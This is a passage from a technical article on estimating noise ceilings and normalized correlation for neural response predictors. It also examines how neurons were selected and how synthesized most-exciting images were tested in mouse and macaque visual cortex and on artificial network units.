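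Their estimate compares two variances that anyone can compute. The variance of the averaged response should be $S + N/n$, and the variance of a single trial's responses should be $S + N$. Solving these two equations for the signal variance gives

$$\hat S = \frac{n\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar r) - \overline{\mathrm{Var}(r_j)}}{n-1}$$

where the bar over $\mathrm{Var}(r_j)$ means an average over trials. For the example unit, ten trials give $(10 \times 1.4 - 5)/9 = 1$, which is correct. The estimate doesn't require the noise to be equally strong for every image, so it also suits spike counts.

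The estimate of signal variance can be negative when the true signal is weak. Sahani and Linden kept only the 92 of 205 recordings in which it was more than one standard error above zero. A fitted model scores too high on its training data and too low on new data, and both errors grow with the noise. To bracket the model's performance, Sahani and Linden plotted both scores against noise for these recordings and extended the trends to zero noise. They concluded that the model captured no more than 40% of the signal variance. The extrapolation describes a population of neurons and cannot provide a ceiling for an individual neuron.

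In 2004 Hsu and colleagues introduced normalized correlation and estimated the ceiling in a different way. It works as follows.

1. Divide the trials at random into two equal halves.
2. Average the responses to each image within each half.
3. Correlate the two sets of averages across images. Call the result $\rho$.
4. Correct for the fact that each half contains only $n/2$ trials, using the formula $2\rho/(1+\rho)$.
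5. Take the square root.
6. Repeat with other random halves and average the results.

The correction in step 4 comes from the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, who published it in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a mental test becomes with more questions. In a recording, trials take the place of questions. Each half has a noise variance of $2N/n$, so the expected value of $\rho$ is $S/(S+2N/n)$. Putting this into the formula gives $S/(S+N/n)$, the square of the ceiling. The halves of the example unit's ten trials correlate at 1/1.8, or 0.556. The correction raises this to 0.714, and its square root, 0.845, is the ceiling.

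There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 trials into two halves, and averaging over only a few of them makes the result imprecise. Schoppe and colleagues showed that the splitting is unnecessary, because Sahani and Linden's signal variance leads to the same normalized correlation directly:

$$\mathrm{CC}_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,\bar r)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f)\,\hat S}}$$

Digital twin studies now commonly use this. For example, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) uses it to score predictions for mouse visual cortex.

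Schoppe and colleagues also argued against the score that Sahani and Linden had used, the share of signal variance that a model explains after subtracting its errors. That share can fall far below zero. A random prediction with the same variance as the signal scores −100%, although it is no more informative than a constant guess, which scores zero. In one of their experiments, on 77 neurons in ferret auditory cortex, a few very negative values pulled the average down to 15%. Setting negative values to zero would have raised it above 19%. Normalized correlation doesn't have this problem because it ignores errors of scale and offset, which are easy to fix afterwards.

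Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, describe a closely related procedure, which they call the across-trial variance method. It first subtracts each trial's average response, so that differences in overall response level between trials don't count as noise. It then computes the variance of each image's responses across trials and averages these variances over images to estimate $N$. Subtracting $N/n$ from the variance of the mean responses gives $S$. The noise ceiling is the square root of the ratio of $S$ to the variance of the mean responses. With centered trials, this method gives exactly the same $S$ as Sahani and Linden's formula.

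The variance across trials needs a divisor of $n-1$, because dividing by $n$ underestimates the noise and makes the ceiling too high. For the example unit, this error raises the ceiling from 0.845 to 0.862 with ten trials, and from 0.577 to 0.816 with two. The order of operations also matters in the split-half method. The 2026 tutorial takes the square root for each split and then averages, whereas Maier and colleagues recommend averaging the corrected values over many splits and then taking the square root. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so taking the roots first lowers the estimate.

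Kindel and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulation. For each neuron and image, they drew 20 values from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the recorded responses. They then correlated the averages of these values with the recorded averages. They regard the result as comparable to Schoppe and colleagues' formula, and for reliable neurons it is. But the recorded averages already contain noise, which the simulation counts as signal, so the ceiling comes out too high. For the example unit with 20 trials, it would be 0.926 instead of the correct 0.913. For a unit whose responses did not depend on the image, it would be 0.71 instead of 0.

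A noise ceiling that is too high makes a predictor look worse than it is. Kindel and colleagues report an average normalized correlation of 0.69 for neurons that fired more than five spikes a second, compared with 0.56 for all neurons. Some of this difference may come from ceilings that were too high for the quieter neurons, if their signals were also weaker.

### Estimating the ceiling for a single trial

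Some predictors make a separate prediction for each trial, for instance because they take the animal's running speed into account. The relevant ceiling for these predictors is $c_1$, which is 0.447 for the example unit.

The simplest estimate is the leave-one-out correlation. It correlates each trial with the mean of all the other trials and averages the results. Walker and colleagues used a version of this, the oracle correlation, when choosing their neurons. Its expected value is

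$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{(S+N)\left(S+\frac{N}{n-1}\right)}}$$

For the example unit with ten trials, the oracle correlation is $1/\sqrt{5 \times 1.444}$, or 0.37. The true single-trial ceiling is higher because a perfect predictor has no noise, while the mean of nine trials still has some. A predictor's correlation can therefore exceed the oracle correlation without indicating an error.

Other researchers correlate each trial with a mean that includes that trial. The trial's noise is then on both sides of the comparison, which raises the correlation to 0.53. Maier and colleagues call this the trial-to-mean correlation. It is higher than the true ceiling as long as the trial's noise variance is at least half the average noise variance across trials.

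A third approach extrapolates from how scores change as the number of trials grows. In a method that Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers train a linear model to predict a held-out trial from a pool of other trials, often recorded from other people. They enlarge the pool step by step, fit the curve $c_\infty(1-e^{-k/\tau})$ to the scores for pools of size $k$, and take the plateau $c_\infty$ as the ceiling.

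This curve flattens too soon. In the simplest version, the prediction for the example unit is the average of the pool. Its correlation with the held-out trial is 0.316 for a pool of four trials and 0.365 for eight. An exponential curve through these two points levels off at 0.374, but a pool of ten trials already exceeds that, and the correlation keeps rising slowly towards 0.447. When the pool contains many recorded units, the linear model also overfits, which lowers its scores further. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may explain why papers using the method so often report predictors that exceed the ceiling.

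The table below shows the result of applying each method to the example unit. The results are for ten trials, except in the last row, and for enough images to make chance errors negligible.

| Method | Estimate | True ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half with Spearman–Brown correction | 0.845 | 0.845 (ten-trial mean) |
| Across-trial variance | 0.845 | 0.845 (ten-trial mean) |
| Leave-one-out correlation | 0.372 | 0.447 (single trial) |
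| Trial-to-mean correlation | 0.529 | 0.447 (single trial) |
| Exponential extrapolation from pools of four and eight | 0.374 | 0.447 (single trial) |

All of these methods need at least two trials of each image. For recordings with only one trial, *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* (2025), a study of auditory neurons, sets the normalized correlation equal to the raw one, which amounts to assuming a ceiling of 1. This convention is cautious, but it would lower the example unit's normalized correlation from 0.71 to 0.32.

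### When the signal itself changes between trials

So far every trial has carried the same signal. Maier and colleagues worked out what each method returns when trials differ in signal as well as in noise. They describe the signal on trial $j$ as a weighted sum of components that are uncorrelated across images and have a variance of 1. The weight $w_{jk}$ measures how strongly the unit expresses component $k$ on that trial. To get the true ceiling for the trial average, first average each component's weight over the trials. The squares of these average weights add up to $A$, the signal variance of the averaged response, and the ceiling is

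$$c_n = \sqrt{\frac{A}{A + N/n}}$$

With many images, the across-trial variance method gives something smaller. If $V$ is the variance of each weight across trials, added up over all the components, the estimate is

$$\hat c_n = \sqrt{\frac{A - V/(n-1)}{A + N/n}}$$

The method counts every difference between trials as noise, including differences in the signal, and so subtracts too much.

Suppose the example unit always responds to one image feature with a weight of 1. It responds to a second feature with a weight of 0.5 when the animal is alert and −0.5 when it is drowsy, and half of the trials fall in each state. The second feature cancels out of the average, so the true ceilings for averaged responses are the same as before, but the estimates are too low. With two trials, the estimate is 0.50 and the true ceiling is 0.577. The shortfall shrinks as trials accumulate, and with ten trials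 the estimate is 0.833 and the true ceiling is 0.845. The split-half method has the same shortfall when averaged over all possible splits, and gives a slightly higher value than the across-trial variance method if the two halves differ in overall variance.

In this example, the true single-trial ceiling is 0.488 for a predictor that knows whether the animal is alert or drowsy. As trials are added, the leave-one-out correlation approaches only 0.436, because the average of the other trials does not reflect the second feature. The trial-to-mean correlation approaches the same value, so it stops being an upper bound. The correct limit for a predictor that sees only the image is 0.436. Walker and colleagues gave their predictor the pupil size and running speed, so it could in principle exceed that limit by predicting state-dependent changes.

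Maier and colleagues tested their formulas on simulated data and three sets of human brain recordings. In an fMRI set, one person saw 100 images 12 times each, and in an EEG set, another person saw 200 images 80 times each. For both, the split-half and across-trial variance methods gave nearly identical results. The third set came from 16 people who watched the same television episode in a scanner, so each "trial" came from a different person. In simulations built to resemble this third set, both methods underestimated the true ceiling for averages, and the trial-to-mean correlation fell below the true single-trial ceiling once there were about eight viewers.

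The simulations also showed that none of these methods can determine the true ceiling if the signal varies across trials by an unknown amount. Many combinations of noise and changing signals produce the same curves but have different true ceilings, so the true ceiling for the average could lie anywhere between the across-trial variance estimate and 1.

Repeated presentations to one animal should come closer to the ideal than recordings from 16 people. But Maier and colleagues point out that, even within one session, a brain may respond differently to a new image than to a familiar one. They did not test recordings from single neurons, so the size of this effect in experiments on most exciting inputs is still unknown.

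They recommend the across-trial variance method for averaged responses, as an estimate when the trials share a signal and as a lower bound when they don't. They also prefer it when the number of trials is odd and so can't be split in half. For single trials with a shared signal, they recommend reporting the leave-one-out correlation as a lower bound and the trial-to-mean correlation as an upper bound. If the signal varies, only lower bounds are available, and they recommend using the highest of several, selected on separate data to avoid choosing one that is high by chance.

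A lower bound on the ceiling gives only a range for the normalized correlation, from the raw correlation up to the raw correlation divided by the bound, or up to 1 if that is smaller. For the alert-and-drowsy unit, a predictor that correlates 0.60 with the ten-trial mean would have a normalized correlation between 0.60 and 0.72.

### Correlation and explained variance

Before the final square root, the split-half method gives 0.714 for the example unit. This is the share of variance that a perfect model would account for, as van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) explain in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*. It can be mistaken for the highest possible correlation because it comes from correlating two sets of responses. Both halves of the data contain noise, which lowers the correlation between them. A perfect model's predictions contain no noise, so they correlate better with the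 data than two noisy sets of responses correlate with each other.

Leaving out the square root makes the ceiling too low and the predictor look too good. The predictor with a raw correlation of 0.60 would get a normalized correlation of 0.60/0.714, or 0.84, instead of 0.71. If an experimenter accepted only neurons with a normalized correlation above 0.8, this neuron would pass only because of the missing square root. A perfect predictor would score 1.18. Leaving out the Spearman–Brown correction as well would raise the first predictor's score to 1.08. The error is largest for the noisiest data. For single trials of the example unit, the mistaken ceiling is 0.2 and the correct one is 0.447. In a systematic analysis of the literature, van Bree and colleagues found that this mistaken reading of the ceiling was the most common one.

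The share of variance is a good ceiling if the score is also a share of variance. *AVID* (2026), a set of fMRI recordings of people imagining scenes in response to sounds, reports its ceiling as $100 \times S/(S+N/2)$ for responses averaged over two repeats. This needs no square root because it is a percentage of variance. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares predictions with people's ratings of images by correlation, and correctly takes the square root of the ratings' corrected split-half reliability. It also allows for noise in the model, whose predictions differed between ten variants, so the ceiling becomes the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

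The same confusion can occur even when the ceiling is calculated correctly. *TRIBE* (2025), which describes a model that predicts fMRI responses to films, uses the right formula for the ceiling and reports an average normalized correlation of 0.54. It then describes this as capturing 54% of the explainable variance, but the share of variance is given by the squared correlation, and squaring 0.54 gives about 29%.

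### What the derivation assumes

The formula for the ceiling depends on four conditions, and breaking each has a different effect.

1. Every trial comes from the same unit. Suppose an electrode shifts after five of the ten trials and picks up a neighboring cell with an unrelated signal of the same strength. The across-trial variance method then gives a ceiling of 0.70. This looks respectable, but it belongs to a mixture of two cells.
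2. The noise is independent between trials. Suppose an animal always sees the images in the same order, and its fatigue adds the same pattern to the responses each time. If this pattern makes up 1 of the 4 units of noise variance, every method based on repeats counts it as signal. The estimated ceiling for ten trials is 0.93, although the best predictor of the response to the image alone could reach only 0.66. Eye movements or changes in heart rate that an image reliably triggers are different. Maier and colleagues count them as part of the signal, because a model of the image could in principle predict them.
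3. The signal is stable. A signal that changes with alertness, familiarity or the passage of days generally makes the estimated ceiling too low.
4. The signal variance is above zero. A unit that responds identically to every image has a ceiling of zero, and its normalized correlation is zero divided by zero. There is no matching condition on the noise, since a unit with zero noise variance simply has a ceiling of 1.

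Noise ceilings are hard to estimate when the signal is weak or absent. For example, if a unit has no signal and a noise variance of 4, and is tested with ten trials of each of 100 images, the variance of its mean responses should be 0.40. By chance, it will be 0.46 or more about one time in seven. The estimated signal variance is then at least 0.06, and the estimated ceiling at least $\sqrt{0.06/0.46}$, or 0.36, even though the unit's responses don't depend on the images. Researchers set negative estimates of signal variance to zero, so the errors don't cancel out across units. Maier and colleagues show that this upward bias shrinks only slowly as the number of images grows. Selecting units by reliability first, as Sahani and Linden did, removes many of these units but keeps some whose estimates are high by chance.

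### A ceiling for the tested images

Signal variance depends on the images as well as the unit, so the ceiling can change even when the unit and its noise stay the same. If the example unit were shown only pictures of similar scenes, its signal variance might fall from 1 to 0.25, and the ten-trial ceiling would drop from 0.845 to 0.62. If the set also included pictures that the unit strongly prefers, the signal variance might rise to 4 and the ceiling to 0.95.

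A predictor's normalized correlation has the same restriction. With noisy recordings of the two-pixel unit, the faulty predictor $3a - b$ would still reach the ceiling for photographs, a normalized correlation of 1, although it overestimates the response to its own preferred image fivefold. Repeated trials with the photographs cannot reveal this error, because they measure only how reliably the unit responds to photographs. Detecting it requires showing the unit the predictor's preferred image.

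## Which neurons were accepted, and how their images did in the brain

Walker and colleagues ran this check on 750 neurons, 150 in each of five mice. Each recording covered more than 2,000 neurons, so they made MEIs for fewer than one in thirteen. How they chose these neurons affects what the results can tell us about the others.

### Choosing neurons by rank

On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each. The repeated photographs provided an oracle correlation for every neuron and a test set for two predictors. One was the deep network, and the other was the same network without the nonlinear steps in its core, which reduces it to a single filter followed by a simple output function. The image that produces the highest output from this linear model is the neuron's linear receptive field.

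They then chose neurons in five steps.

1. Keep the half of the neurons with the highest oracle correlations.
2. Drop any neuron within 10 micrometers of the edge of the imaged area, where a small shift of the microscope could lose it on a later day.
3. Score both predictors on each neuron relative to its oracle correlation, and keep the neurons that rank in the top 30% for both.
4. Go through these from the largest gap between the two scores to the smallest, skipping any neuron within 20 micrometers of one already kept, since the two might be the same cell.
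5. Take the 150 neurons for which the deep network most outdid the linear model.

The first four steps left between 206 and 346 neurons per mouse.

Steps 1, 3 and 5 rank neurons against others in the same recording, and none requires a score within a set distance of the noise ceiling. Suppose the deep network's scores range evenly from 0.6 to 0.9 in one recording and from 0.1 to 0.4 in another. The top 30% then starts at 0.81 in the first and 0.31 in the second, so a neuron scoring 0.75 would fail in the first recording, while one scoring 0.35 could pass in the second. The last step was also stricter for some mice than others, keeping 150 of 206 neurons from the first mouse and 150 of 346 from the fifth.

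Showing 150 MEIs and 150 linear receptive fields 20 times each takes about an hour and a half, so the experimenters had to limit how many neurons they tested, and ranking was a sensible way to choose them. But a ranking doesn't set a standard that another laboratory could apply to a different brain area or to a network.

Across all the neurons in the five mice, the deep network reached 77.8% of oracle performance. Walker and colleagues got this figure by plotting each neuron's model correlation against its oracle correlation and taking the slope of a straight line fitted through the origin. The slope depends mostly on the reliable neurons, because a neuron with an oracle correlation of 0.6 counts nine times as much as one with 0.2. The team held the running and pupil signals constant for this calculation so that predicting the animal's state could not raise the score.

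The oracle correlation is lower than the true single-trial ceiling, so 77.8% overstates performance relative to that ceiling. For a neuron with the same signal and noise as the example unit, it corresponds to 65% of the ceiling.

### How the images did in mice

To find the same cells again, Walker and colleagues matched three-dimensional images of the tissue from different days. They confirmed the matches by comparing the cells' responses to a repeated set of photographs. They then showed the MEIs and linear receptive fields in random order, all with the same mean brightness and contrast.

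The MEI evoked the stronger response in 569 of the 750 neurons, and the difference was significant in 228. Only ten neurons responded significantly more to the linear receptive field. If the two images had been equally good for every neuron, chance would have produced about 19 such cases.

In the fifth mouse, they compared the MEIs with three more kinds of image. The first was a Gabor patch, a small set of stripes that fades out towards its edges, which is the textbook description of what a V1 neuron prefers. For each neuron, they searched a grid of positions, sizes, orientations, stripe widths and phases for the patch with the highest predicted response. The second was the photograph with the highest predicted response among 5,000 new ones, each masked to the region that the MEI covers and adjusted to the same contrast. The third was the same photograph without the mask.

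| Comparison image | MEI stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field (five mice) | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch (one mouse) | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, masked (one mouse) | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, unmasked (one mouse) | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The Gabor result is strong evidence against the textbook description for these neurons, but every patch in the grid had a circular outline, so the search did not cover long, narrow ones.

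The photographs did better, with eleven neurons responding significantly more to the masked photograph than to their MEI, where chance would produce about four. So for at least a few neurons, the predictor's preferred image was not the neuron's. The photographs were also at a disadvantage, because each was the best of only 5,000. Ding, Tran and colleagues later ran more than 41 million crops of photographs through similar predictors (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026). About 0.006% of the crops, or roughly 2,500, had a predicted response of at least 85% of the response to the MEI. These crops were unevenly distributed across neurons, and only 37% of the neurons had more than 20.

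The MEIs were also specific to their neurons. Walker and colleagues compared each neuron's predicted and recorded responses to the MEIs shown to its mouse, including those made for other neurons, and found an average single-trial correlation of 0.68.

### Selecting for a large gap

Many of the MEIs contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. Walker and colleagues concluded that even mouse V1 neurons prefer more complex features than the oriented edges Hubel and Wiesel described. Their selection rule favors this conclusion because it tends to remove both classic types of edge detector.

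A simple cell responds to an edge at one exact position. A linear model can predict such a cell nearly as well as a deep network, so the gap between their scores is small and the cell ranks low in the last step. A complex cell responds to an edge of the right orientation at any position in its receptive field. A single filter predicts this badly, because an edge that matches the filter at one position doesn't match it at another, so a complex cell is likely to fail step 3. In the standard models, both types respond best to Gabor patches.

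The rule was reasonable for the experiment's main purpose, because a test of whether deep networks find better images than linear models works best on neurons for which the two models differ. The rule also required a good linear fit, so each neuron had a meaningful linear receptive field to compare with its MEI. The results show that some mouse V1 neurons prefer complex patterns, but they can't show what share of V1 neurons do.

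Later work suggests that the share is substantial in mice. Ding and colleagues synthesized sets of strongly activating images for 10,228 V1 neurons from 14 mice. Only a small subset behaved like complex cells, while many others preferred a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field and a texture in the other.

Macaques seem to differ. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) found that the MEIs of macaque V1 neurons showed oriented edges and gratings, much as textbooks describe. Species is probably the main reason for the difference, but the groups also selected their neurons differently. The macaque study did not rank neurons by how far a deep model outperformed a linear one, and no one has applied the same selection rule to both species.

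### Good scores on photographs

Strong responses are rare, so the scores used for acceptance are a weak guide to the preferred image. In the fifth mouse, the deep network predicted that only 1.6% of the masked photographs would drive a typical neuron to more than half of its response to the MEI, and 0.04% to more than three quarters. If the photographs from the first day were similar, about two of the 4,477 training images drove a typical neuron above three quarters, and probably none of the 100 test images did.

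The correlation on the test set therefore measures how well the predictor ranks weak and moderate responses. A predictor could be badly wrong about the strongest responses and still have almost the same correlation, just as the two-pixel predictor $3a - b$ had a perfect score on photographs but chose the wrong image.

Conversely, an image can drive a neuron well but predict its other responses poorly. Walker and colleagues used each neuron's MEI as a linear filter to predict its responses to the 100 test photographs. The linear receptive field predicted them better, even though it drove most of the neurons less strongly.

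They addressed the problem by testing the synthesized images in the animal. This test needs no noise ceiling because it compares two measured responses. It can show that an MEI evokes a stronger response than a particular alternative, but it can't rule out the existence of a better image.

It also leaves the acceptance rule untested. All 750 neurons had passed, so we can't tell whether the MEIs of rejected neurons would have done worse. An experimenter could find out by synthesizing MEIs for randomly chosen neurons and plotting how often the MEI wins at each normalized correlation. If the win rate dropped sharply for neurons below some correlation, that correlation would be a well-founded threshold.

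### Accuracy without a filter

Kindel and colleagues used public recordings that contained 392 macaque V1 neurons with receptive fields centered on the images. They used 37 of these to design their network and reported its accuracy on the other 355, without excluding any for noisy or weak responses. Some of the 355 were small clusters of cells that the original experimenters could not separate. Those experimenters had selected neurons by their responses to images and reported results for only 207.

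The raw correlation averaged 0.493. The normalized correlation was 0.556 for all neurons and 0.69 for those that fired more than five spikes a second. Squaring the normalized correlations gives a rough share of the signal variance explained, about 31% and 48%. Both figures come from the same network fitted to the same recordings, and the second is higher because it leaves out the quieter neurons.

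These figures can't be compared directly with Walker and colleagues' 77.8%. Kindel and colleagues divided by an estimated ceiling for the average of 20 trials and weighted every neuron equally, while Walker and colleagues used the oracle correlation, which is lower, and a slope that favors reliable neurons. Kindel and colleagues' average better describes a typical recorded cell. But they worked with finished recordings and could not show the animals the images they synthesized, so their accuracy figures are the only evidence for those images.

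### Driving sites in monkey V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, tested synthesized images in macaque V4. They built a predictor for each recording site from the internal activity of AlexNet, an image classifier, and used the predictors to search for two kinds of images. The first kind was meant to push a single site's activity as high as possible. The second was meant to drive one site while keeping others quiet, which is a harder test because the predictors have to be right about several sites at once.

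The images pushed the targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels of activity. Bashivan and colleagues also report independent control of whole populations of sites to a degree no one had achieved before, though they call the method "not yet perfect".

The meaning of "naturally occurring" depends on the images used for comparison. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024), which reused the recordings to test predictions for unfamiliar kinds of image, reports that the natural-looking set had 640 grayscale pictures. Each showed one of 64 computer-rendered objects, such as a car, a chair or a face, on a random natural background. A larger and more varied set might have included images that drove the neurons more strongly.

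Noise is less of a concern. Each picture appeared between 31 and 51 times, and with 40 trials even the example unit would have a noise ceiling of 0.95. The little noise that remains biases the comparison against the synthesized images, because the highest of 640 averages was probably raised by noise.

### Fixed thresholds

More recent studies tend to use a fixed cutoff instead of ranks. Franke and colleagues kept neurons whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with the average recorded response. This retained 84% of their V1 neurons but only 52% of their V4 neurons. Lad and colleagues used the same cutoff on the same recordings.

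The cutoff of 0.4 applies to the raw correlation, not the normalized one, so, like ranking, it sets no fixed standard for how good a predictor must be. A neuron with a ceiling of 0.5 needs a normalized correlation of 0.8 to pass, which means the predictor has to capture 64% of its signal variance. For a very reliable neuron with a ceiling of 0.98, 17% is enough. The cutoff therefore rejects noisy neurons even when their predictors are good, and can accept reliable neurons whose predictors are poor. Accepting poor predictors is the greater danger for preferred images, because they miss part of the neuron's real selectivity.

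As a second check, Franke and colleagues scored their MEIs with independently trained predictors, which had the same architecture with new starting weights for V1 and an entirely different architecture for V4. The MEIs consistently ranked near the top when compared with 200,000 photographs at matched contrast, so they are unlikely to depend on quirks of a single network. But the new predictors were trained on the same recordings as the original ones, so they could share any error that comes from gaps in those recordings.

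Lad and colleagues had no such second check on the images they generated from their descriptions and relied only on the original digital twin. For 96.1% of neurons in each area, the best generated image had a higher predicted response than 95% of natural images. They acknowledge that only experiments in animals can show whether the cutoff of 0.4 is sufficient.

Other studies set lower thresholds, partly because they need less from the predictor. *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons* (2026) requires a correlation of 0.2 between a mouse neuron's responses and those of its digital twin, which keeps 11,326 of 12,894 neurons. The study uses the twin to locate the center of the receptive field, and a predictor can get that position right while being wrong about the preferred pattern.

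Ding and colleagues excluded only neurons with a noise ceiling below 0.1 (0.2% of the total) when they reported their predictors' accuracy. The median normalized correlation across 33,714 neurons was 0.71, so for a typical neuron the predictors captured about half of the signal variance. They then tested synthesized images on 500 neurons in eight mice. The median correlation between predicted and recorded responses to the MEIs was 0.74.

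The predictors were less accurate about exact response levels. For each neuron, Ding and colleagues also synthesized 20 other images, as different from one another as possible, that were predicted to evoke about 85% of the response to the MEI. In the animals, they evoked 75% on average. A predictor with a respectable score can therefore find images that evoke strong responses and still overestimate how strong those responses will be.

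### A ceiling on how far a region can be driven

A noise ceiling limits a correlation but doesn't indicate how strongly a good image should drive a neuron. An experimenter who measures a modest response therefore can't tell whether the image was poor or the neuron couldn't respond much more strongly. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to address this problem for language in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*.

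They used fMRI recordings of three people listening to 20 hours of stories. For each voxel, a cube of brain tissue 2.6 millimeters across, they fitted a linear predictor to the internal activity of a large language model. About 40% of voxels had a test correlation above 0.15, and from these they chose 500 varied voxels per person. They then gave each voxel a stability score, which measures how well two predictors built from different language models agreed about it. From the 40 most stable voxels in each person, they picked 17 by hand.

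For each of these 51 voxels, a language model condensed the phrases with the highest predicted responses into a short description, such as "food preparation", and wrote a story paragraph about that topic. The same people then read the stories in the scanner. Forty-one of the voxels responded more to their own paragraph than to the others, and the average difference across all 51 was 0.198 standard deviations.

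To judge whether this was a lot or a little, Antonello and colleagues estimated a ceiling on the increase itself:

$$d_{\text{ceiling}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho}}\; d_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $d_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted increase, $r$ is the correlation between predicted and measured activity during the new stories, and $\rho$ is the voxel's reliability in a single session. Dividing $r$ by $\sqrt{\rho}$ gives a normalized correlation, so the formula shrinks the predicted increase according to the predictor's accuracy after correcting for noise.

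Some predictions were more than ten standard deviations from the mean, far outside anything the scanner recorded, so predictions were clipped before the ceiling was calculated. The result depends heavily on the clipping threshold. For the one person who read enough stories for this analysis, clipping at 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations gave an average ceiling of 0.53, 0.71 or 0.83 standard deviations. The measured increase was 0.26, which is 49%, 37% or 32% of the ceiling, respectively.

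This number is better understood as an expected increase than as a limit. With clipping at 2, four of the 17 voxels exceeded their own ceilings. For two others, the normalized correlation was about 1.2, which is impossible for a true correlation and probably reflects their very low estimated reliabilities of 0.07 and 0.08. The more serious problem is that the ceiling comes from the predictor under test, so it will be too low if the predictor underestimates how strongly a voxel can respond. A real limit would be the voxel's response to the best possible stimulus, which is what the search is meant to find.

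Antonello and colleagues also examined why some voxels failed to respond. The paragraphs matched their descriptions and raised the predictors' outputs as intended, so the fault probably lay in the predictors, although all of them had passed the accuracy threshold. Antonello and colleagues point out that a wrong predictor can still score well because the test data are noisy and cover a limited range of language. The stability score was the best guide to which voxels would respond. Even among voxels chosen for high stability, those on which the two predictors agreed more closely tended to respond more strongly to their paragraphs.

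## Network units in place of neurons

A trained vision network gives exact responses and accepts any image, which removes both problems that let Antonello and colleagues' wrong predictors score well. An experimenter who uses one of its units in place of a neuron gets better data than any animal could provide. Whether a fitted predictor is still useful depends on what else the experimenter can get from the network, especially its weights.

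### The four steps with a network unit

Walker and colleagues trained their predictors on 4,477 photographs per mouse. A network can process all 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, within hours, and each pass gives the response of every unit at once. One presentation per image is enough, because a second would produce the same response. The unit also stays the same throughout the recording, with no fatigue, electrode drift or eye movements to alter its response.

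Squared error is the natural choice for fitting the predictor because a unit's response to a given image doesn't vary. The Poisson loss allows larger errors on strong responses because those vary more in neurons, which isn't a concern here. The predictor has no noise to memorize, but it can still overfit. If it has more free weights than training images, it may match the responses to all of those images and mispredict the responses to others.

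The biggest change is how soon the experimenter can test an MEI after inversion. Walker and colleagues had to wait for another day's recording to test theirs. A network unit responds to its MEI in a fraction of a second, and the experimenter can add the result to the training data immediately.

In the two-pixel example, photographs could not determine $k$ in the predictor $(1+k)a + (1-k)b$. For the faulty predictor's preferred image, $(0.95, -0.32)$, this formula gives $0.63 + 1.26k$. The real unit's response was 0.63, so only $k = 0$ fits the new measurement. Measuring the response to a single synthesized image therefore corrects an error that no number of photographs could reveal. A real predictor has many more undetermined directions and would need many rounds of synthesis and measurement, but each round supplies the kind of image that the predictor gets wrong.

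Acceptance is the step that doesn't carry over so easily, because without variation between trials the noise ceiling is simply 1.

### When the weights are available

An experimenter who has the network's weights can run activation maximization on the unit itself, as Nguyen and colleagues assume when they describe the technique. A fitted predictor at best matches the unit, and any difference between them can only make the search less accurate.

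The predictor can still be useful as a compact description of a unit deep inside a large network, if it predicts that unit with only a handful of readable filters. But it adds nothing to what the network's weights already provide for finding the preferred image.

### When only the activations are readable

Some networks are available only through an interface that accepts an image and returns numbers without revealing the weights. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, suggest that their direct search, XDream, could help to decipher such a network. The experimenter can usually measure only output units, such as the score for one class, because few interfaces expose the intermediate layers. Much like a neuroscientist, the experimenter has no gradient to follow, and each query takes time or costs money.

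Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream on networks whose weights they had but did not use. The search works as follows.

1. Start with 20 random codes, which are lists of numbers that a generator network turns into pictures.
2. Show the 20 pictures to the unit and record its activations.
3. Give each code a chance of becoming a parent that grows exponentially with its activation.
4. Make each new code from two parents, taking some of its numbers from one and the rest from the other, and change some of them at random.
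5. Repeat for 500 generations, which makes 10,000 presentations.

The 2019 preprint defines the chance in step 3 as proportional to

$$w_i = \exp\left(\frac{s\,(y_i - y_{\min})}{\sigma_y}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the activation for picture $i$, $y_{\min}$ is the lowest activation in the generation, $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the activations, and $s$ sets how strongly the search favors the best codes. At the default of $s = 2$, a picture that scores one standard deviation higher than another is about 7.4 times as likely to become a parent. Weaker pictures can still become parents, which keeps the population varied.

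One target was the output unit for goldfish in CaffeNet, a version of the image classifier AlexNet. The unit's highest response to any of the 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs was 40.55, to a picture of a goldfish. An image's relative activation is the unit's response to it divided by this maximum. XDream's image produced a response of 72.42, a relative activation of 1.79. With the same number of presentations, the best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs produced a response of 30.67, a relative activation of 0.76. Xiao and Kreiman call any image with a relative activation above 1 a "super stimulus".

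They repeated the test on about 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. In 26 of the 28 layers, XDream's images activated the units significantly more strongly than the best photograph in ImageNet did. The two exceptions were early layers, one in Inception-v3 and one in Inception-ResNet-v2.

XDream's generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, but the search did not require a network trained on the same photographs. It also found super stimuli in all four layers of a network trained on pictures of places. In the preprint, a search that changed pixels directly did poorly in most layers, but it did about as well as the learned generators in CaffeNet's second convolutional layer, where units prefer simple patterns.

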